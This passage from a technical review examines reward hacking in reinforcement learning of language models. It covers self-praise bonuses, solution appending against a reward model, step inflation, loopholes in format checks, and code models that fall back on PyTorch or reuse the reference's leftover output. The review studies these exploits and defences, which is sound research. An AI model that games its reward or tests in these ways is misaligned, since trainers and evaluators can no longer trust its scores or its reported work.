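In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's weaknesses a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known weakness. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second checked for a particular feature, such as certain words or praise of the response itself. Each response with the feature got a bonus of 0.5.

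They trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On the instruction data, hacking began around update 116 for specific words, 301 for a particular format and 478 for self-praise. On both datasets, the policy discovered a feature sooner if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones early in training. Training reinforces such a feature along with the good responses, even before the policy exploits the bonus directly.

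Rewarding self-praise hurt performance the most. On an instruction-following benchmark, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The corresponding scores on HealthBench were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

This case is the closest of these to solution appending, because a policy can add the same praise to any response, good or bad. Unlike solution appending, it needs no solved exercise, and the bonus does not depend on confusing the first judge. The researchers chose both the bias and the size of the bonus, so the experiment shows how a policy responds to a known bias but not how common such biases are in real judges.

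One remedy that takes little extra compute is to vary the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every update. Removing 30–50% worked best, and scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard and 7% on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. If the criteria are weighted equally, dropout leaves the expected reward before normalisation unchanged. A policy can therefore still raise its average reward by covering more criteria, so dropout does not remove the incentive for inflation. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead corrects defects in the rubrics before training, which could help if the rubrics lack criteria for accuracy or conciseness.

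## What format checks block and what they leave open

Rahman and colleagues stopped solution appending by adding a format check, without changing the judge. A solution passes the check only if it has exactly one answer tag, exactly one boxed expression (the frame around a final result) and no text after the answer. A solution that breaks any of these rules gets a reward of 0, even if the judge's verdict is Yes.

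### The three rules applied to actual responses

The walking-speed response has a single answer tag, containing 2.5, as the first rule requires, but it breaks two other rules. The matrix exercise that follows ends in another box, so the response has at least two boxed expressions, and the whole exercise comes after the answer. Either violation alone would have reduced the reward from 1 to 0.

The researchers do not test the rules separately, so their results cannot show which are necessary. The ban on text after the answer would have been enough to reject the printed response. The other two rules close a loophole in that ban. If a program looked for extra text only after the last answer tag or the last box, a policy could end its appended exercise with a second tag or box and pass the check.

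A rule in *PrAg-PO* (2026) has this loophole. It requires fewer than 70 characters after the last boxed answer, so a response that ended with the boxed matrix would pass. The rule was meant to stop gibberish after the answer, not to stop a response from adding a second problem.

The ScalePRM rules also accept many responses that have little in common:

| Response | One answer tag | One boxed expression | Nothing after the answer |
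|---|---|---|---|
| Walking-speed response as printed | yes | no | no |
| The same response, cut off after 2.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Matrix exercise written as extra steps, with its result as the only final answer | yes | yes | yes |
| 39-step solution to the number-base problem | yes | yes | yes |
| Whole solution inside a single step tag | yes | yes | yes |

None of the rules limits the number of steps, so step inflation continued with the check on. The check cannot prevent step reduction either.

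### What a layout rule cannot verify

A program that counts tags and boxes can find the final answer, but it cannot determine which question the answer belongs to. A response would pass the format check if the policy solved the matrix exercise in its last few steps and put (½ −5) in the only answer tag. It would also pass if it stopped at 2.5, a speed, when the question asked for minutes. Only the judge could catch either mistake.

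A well-formatted response can get a high score when its mathematics is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) shows such a response from a policy trained on a process reward model's scores. The response is neatly divided into steps and scores highly, but it contains a basic reasoning error and reaches the wrong answer.

One likely reason the policy did not move its exercises in front of the answer is that it hardly ever wrote such a response in the first place. Dropping the real problem halfway through, solving another one and giving that result as the final answer is more unusual than adding a new question after a finished answer, and fine-tuning on tidy solutions would have made it rarer still. The judge may also notice a change of subject more easily in the middle of a solution. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the policy might still find this version of the exploit in a longer run.

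When there is no known answer to check against, one option is to add the missing case to the judge's training data by pairing problems with correct solutions to other problems and labelling these pairs "No". Zhao and colleagues used the same approach against near-empty responses, and it worked well on a fixed set of them.

### How a multiplied check affects training

The figures below follow from the reward formula and GRPO's normalisation. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, an appended exercise no longer earns a reward. If the judge also rejects the other responses, all 16 rewards are 0 and so are all the advantages, so the check removes the gain from appending without penalising it.

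The punishment for appending comes from problems that the policy can solve. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions are correct and one of the 12 has an exercise appended. That solution gets 0 and the other 11 get 1, so its advantage is −1.48 and theirs is 0.67. The policy learns to stop after its answer on these problems, and the habit should carry over to harder ones, just as appending probably spread from harder problems to easier ones.

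Adding a bonus would have worked much less well. Suppose the reward were the judge's verdict plus 0.2 for a valid layout. If no response solved the problem, one with an appended exercise that the judge accepted would get 1, and the 15 wrong responses with valid layouts would each get 0.2. After normalisation, the response with the appended exercise would have an advantage of 3.87, the same as with no format check. The bonus would discourage appending only on problems with correct solutions, where a correct solution earns 1.2 with a valid layout and 1 without.

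A well-formatted exercise that the judge rejects would earn more than an accepted one only if the format bonus exceeded 1, the full value of a Yes verdict. Bonuses of about this size cause other problems.

### A large bonus that discouraged useful actions

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. It can then request more frames from a chosen part of the video, ask which frame appears at a given time, or answer. Each request must follow a fixed syntax.

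When the researchers added a format reward comparable to the reward for a correct answer, the number of requests fell rapidly early in training. Each request risked a syntax error, which would result in a reward of zero. Answering immediately, even with a random guess, was a safe way to earn the format reward.

An invented example shows how the size of the format bonus decides this. Suppose an immediate guess is right 30% of the time and always has a valid format. Requesting frames raises accuracy to 50% when the syntax is valid, but one attempt in four has invalid syntax and earns nothing. With 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for format, guessing earns 1.3 on average and requesting frames earns 0.75 · 1.5, or about 1.13. Without the format bonus, guessing earns 0.3 and requesting frames earns 0.375. Here, any format bonus above 0.3 makes guessing the better choice.

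He and colleagues dropped the format reward. A malformed request already ended the attempt and forfeited the answer reward, so in effect the reward was still multiplied by a format check. They later multiplied the reward by a second rule-based test, which gives zero if the model's actions contradict its stated reasoning, for example when it decides to look at one part of the video but requests another. This test also raised accuracy.

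They also found that such conditions have limits. When they added a small bonus for each additional turn, training collapsed into meaningless text, even when only correct answers received the bonus. ScalePRM's step-augmented reward has a similar weakness, despite its format check.

### Banned words in generated code

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each kernel had to replace a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A correct kernel received a reward of 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one received zero.

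Some models called PyTorch, which gave a correct result at the reference's speed and a reward of about 1.3. Others wrote a faulty kernel with code to fall back on PyTorch if it failed, or inherited the reference program and added nothing. The researchers then set the reward to zero for any code that contained PyTorch's own operators or the keywords "try", "except" or "pass".

The researchers' explanation matches the one for solution appending: normalisation strongly reinforces rare cheats on tasks the model cannot solve. A stronger base model cheated less, but when asked to combine several operations into one kernel, it rewrote only the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers then tightened the rules again.

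These rules are blunt, since an honest program can also contain "try". They also target only tricks that Baronio and colleagues had already seen. Banning words could not fix one flaw in the original test. The test ran the reference program first, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could reuse memory that still held the reference's output and pass as correct. The researchers had to change the test to run the kernel before the reference.

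The final model produced a correct kernel for 82% of test tasks, compared with 56% for its base model, when each model had 16 series of eight attempts. Training on several rounds of feedback also contributed to the improvement, so the difference does not measure the effect of the checks alone.

### When an added format reward helps

More evidence for multiplying comes from *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), in which a model had to deliver files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. The model could write plain text into a file with a Word extension and still get partial credit from a judge that assessed only the text. The training reward collapsed after update 40 when nothing checked the files, but kept rising when the reward included a file check as a multiplier.

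*Right in the Right Way* (2026) directly compares adding and multiplying scores, though for a different pair. One score came from a program that tests the code, and the other from a discriminator, a model that could detect hacked solutions. The choice made little difference when the policy fixed bugs, but a large difference on a number puzzle where cheating was easy to learn, because a detected cheat still earned the first score when the two were added. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends counting format only when the answer is right.

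But *PrAg-PO* reports that simple added format rewards often worked best in mathematics, and that its 70-character rule could make training collapse early. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a moderate format reward for code that runs was helpful. Without it, rewards were too rare for the model to learn well at first. When format made up half the total weight, performance dropped to 48.5%, because the model wrote simple code that ran but did not solve the problem.

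The policy's starting point probably explains much of the disagreement. If only one response in 20 has a valid format and one in ten of those is correct, a reward multiplied by the format check is positive for one response in 200. Only about 8% of groups of 16 responses would contain any success. ScalePRM's policy had already learned the format in fine-tuning, so it did not need a bonus to discover it. A developer who skips fine-tuning could start with a small added bonus and switch to a multiplied check once most responses are valid.

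### The missing definition of the step penalty

Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties for the two patterns that the format check leaves open, but they don't define the term. Their paper gives no formula, size or threshold, and it doesn't link to code that would supply one.

Step inflation and step reduction need opposite corrections. A deduction for every step would restrain inflation under Selective Advantage, but it would add to the pressure to write a single step under Global Step-Reward, where the penalty would have to apply to solutions with too few steps. The penalty must therefore consist of either two different rules or one rule with both a lower and an upper limit on the number of steps.

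*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) defines its penalties in full. It deducts 0.3 from the reward if the judge finds that a solution goes in circles without reaching the correct answer, and 0.5 if the final answer has no box. The reward never falls below 0. The deduction for going in circles would not have stopped the 39-step solution, because that solution reaches the correct answer.

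How a penalty enters the reward matters as much as its size. Suppose a developer deducts 0.01 per step from the verdict. If all 16 solutions to a problem fail, 15 with 20 steps and one with 5, the 5-step solution gets an advantage of 3.87, and the policy learns to give up early on hard problems. Multiplying the verdict by a factor that falls with the number of steps avoids this, because every failed solution then gets a reward of 0, whatever its length.

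For this reason, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) recommends multiplying the reward by a length factor. In its experiments with rewards between 0 and 1, this shortened responses without lowering the task reward. Deductions that applied only above a reward threshold gave worse results and overly short responses. Multiplication can still penalise length too strongly when every solution in a group is correct, because normalisation then magnifies small differences in length.

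Length penalties can fail quickly. When Baronio and colleagues tried one on a 14-billion-parameter model, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after ten updates.

A simple alternative would be a fourth format rule requiring, say, 5 to 25 steps. It would reject both the 39-step solution and the one-step solutions, and treat all solutions within the range equally. A policy could still pad up to 25 steps, or write four trivial steps and put the real work in a fifth. This rule would check only layout, so it would have the same limits as the checks for tags and boxes. Clip, Delta and the minimum rule instead change how much reward an extra step adds.

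### Accuracy with the format check

With the check in place, the ScalePRM policy trained on PRM-CoT's verdicts averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained on a ground-truth reward. Both policies made a single attempt at each problem and always chose the most likely next token.

Small test sets make such results less reliable. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. PRM-CoT's policy solved nine of the 2024 problems and six of the 2025 problems, while the policy trained with ground truth solved eight and five. These two additional problems account for 1.1 points of the 3.5-point gap between the averages.

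Rahman and colleagues also sampled 16 solutions per problem and averaged their accuracy, which reduces the role of luck. The six-benchmark averages in the last column are calculated from their results for each set:

| Reward in training | One attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.64% |
| Ground truth | 43.9% | 41.43% |
| PRM verdict | 44.1% | 40.28% |
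| PRM-CoT verdict | 47.4% | 45.15% |

PRM-CoT still leads ground truth by 3.7 points and is ahead on all six sets. The gain is largest on the three small contest sets (4.0 points on AIME 2024, 6.9 on AIME 2025 and 5.9 on AMC 2023) and between 1.1 and 2.3 points on the other three. The PRM leads ground truth slightly in the first column but trails it in the second, so the format check alone does not make a judge better than known answers.

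When a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, ground truth slightly outperforms PRM-CoT on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions, by 49.9% to 49.1%, and the two tie on MATH-500. The paper reports these results but also states that PRM-CoT beats ground truth on every measure and benchmark.

Averaging over 16 attempts does not add problems to the test sets or show how much a second training run would differ, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The comparison may also favour PRM-CoT because the published formula for the ground-truth reward contains no format check. If that run had none, the two policies differed in layout training as well as in the source of the reward, and PRM-CoT's answers might have been tidier and so easier for the test program to read. Training on ground truth with the same format check would remove this doubt.

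To compare ways of using the judge's output, the researchers report averages over MATH-500 and the two AIME sets:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | 38% |
| PRM-CoT, verdict alone (Process-Aware Rewards) | 41.13% |
| PRM-CoT, Global Step-Reward | 41.19% |
| PRM-CoT, Selective Advantage | 44.0% |

One AIME problem shifts this average by 1.1 points if each problem gets a single attempt. The 0.06-point difference between the verdict alone and Global Step-Reward is therefore negligible. Selective Advantage leads by 2.9 points, the equivalent of two or three AIME problems. The researchers publish no 16-attempt results for Selective Advantage.

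These averages also don't match the results for the individual sets. For the verdict alone, the same three sets average 45.1% with one attempt and 44.3% over 16, both above the 44.0% reported for Selective Advantage. For ground truth, they average 42.4% and 40.3% instead of 38%. The figures may come from different points in training, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so it is uncertain whether Selective Advantage ranks above the verdict alone.

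The paper also does not specify which of these runs used a step penalty, so part of Selective Advantage's lead could come from a penalty rather than from the choice of steps.
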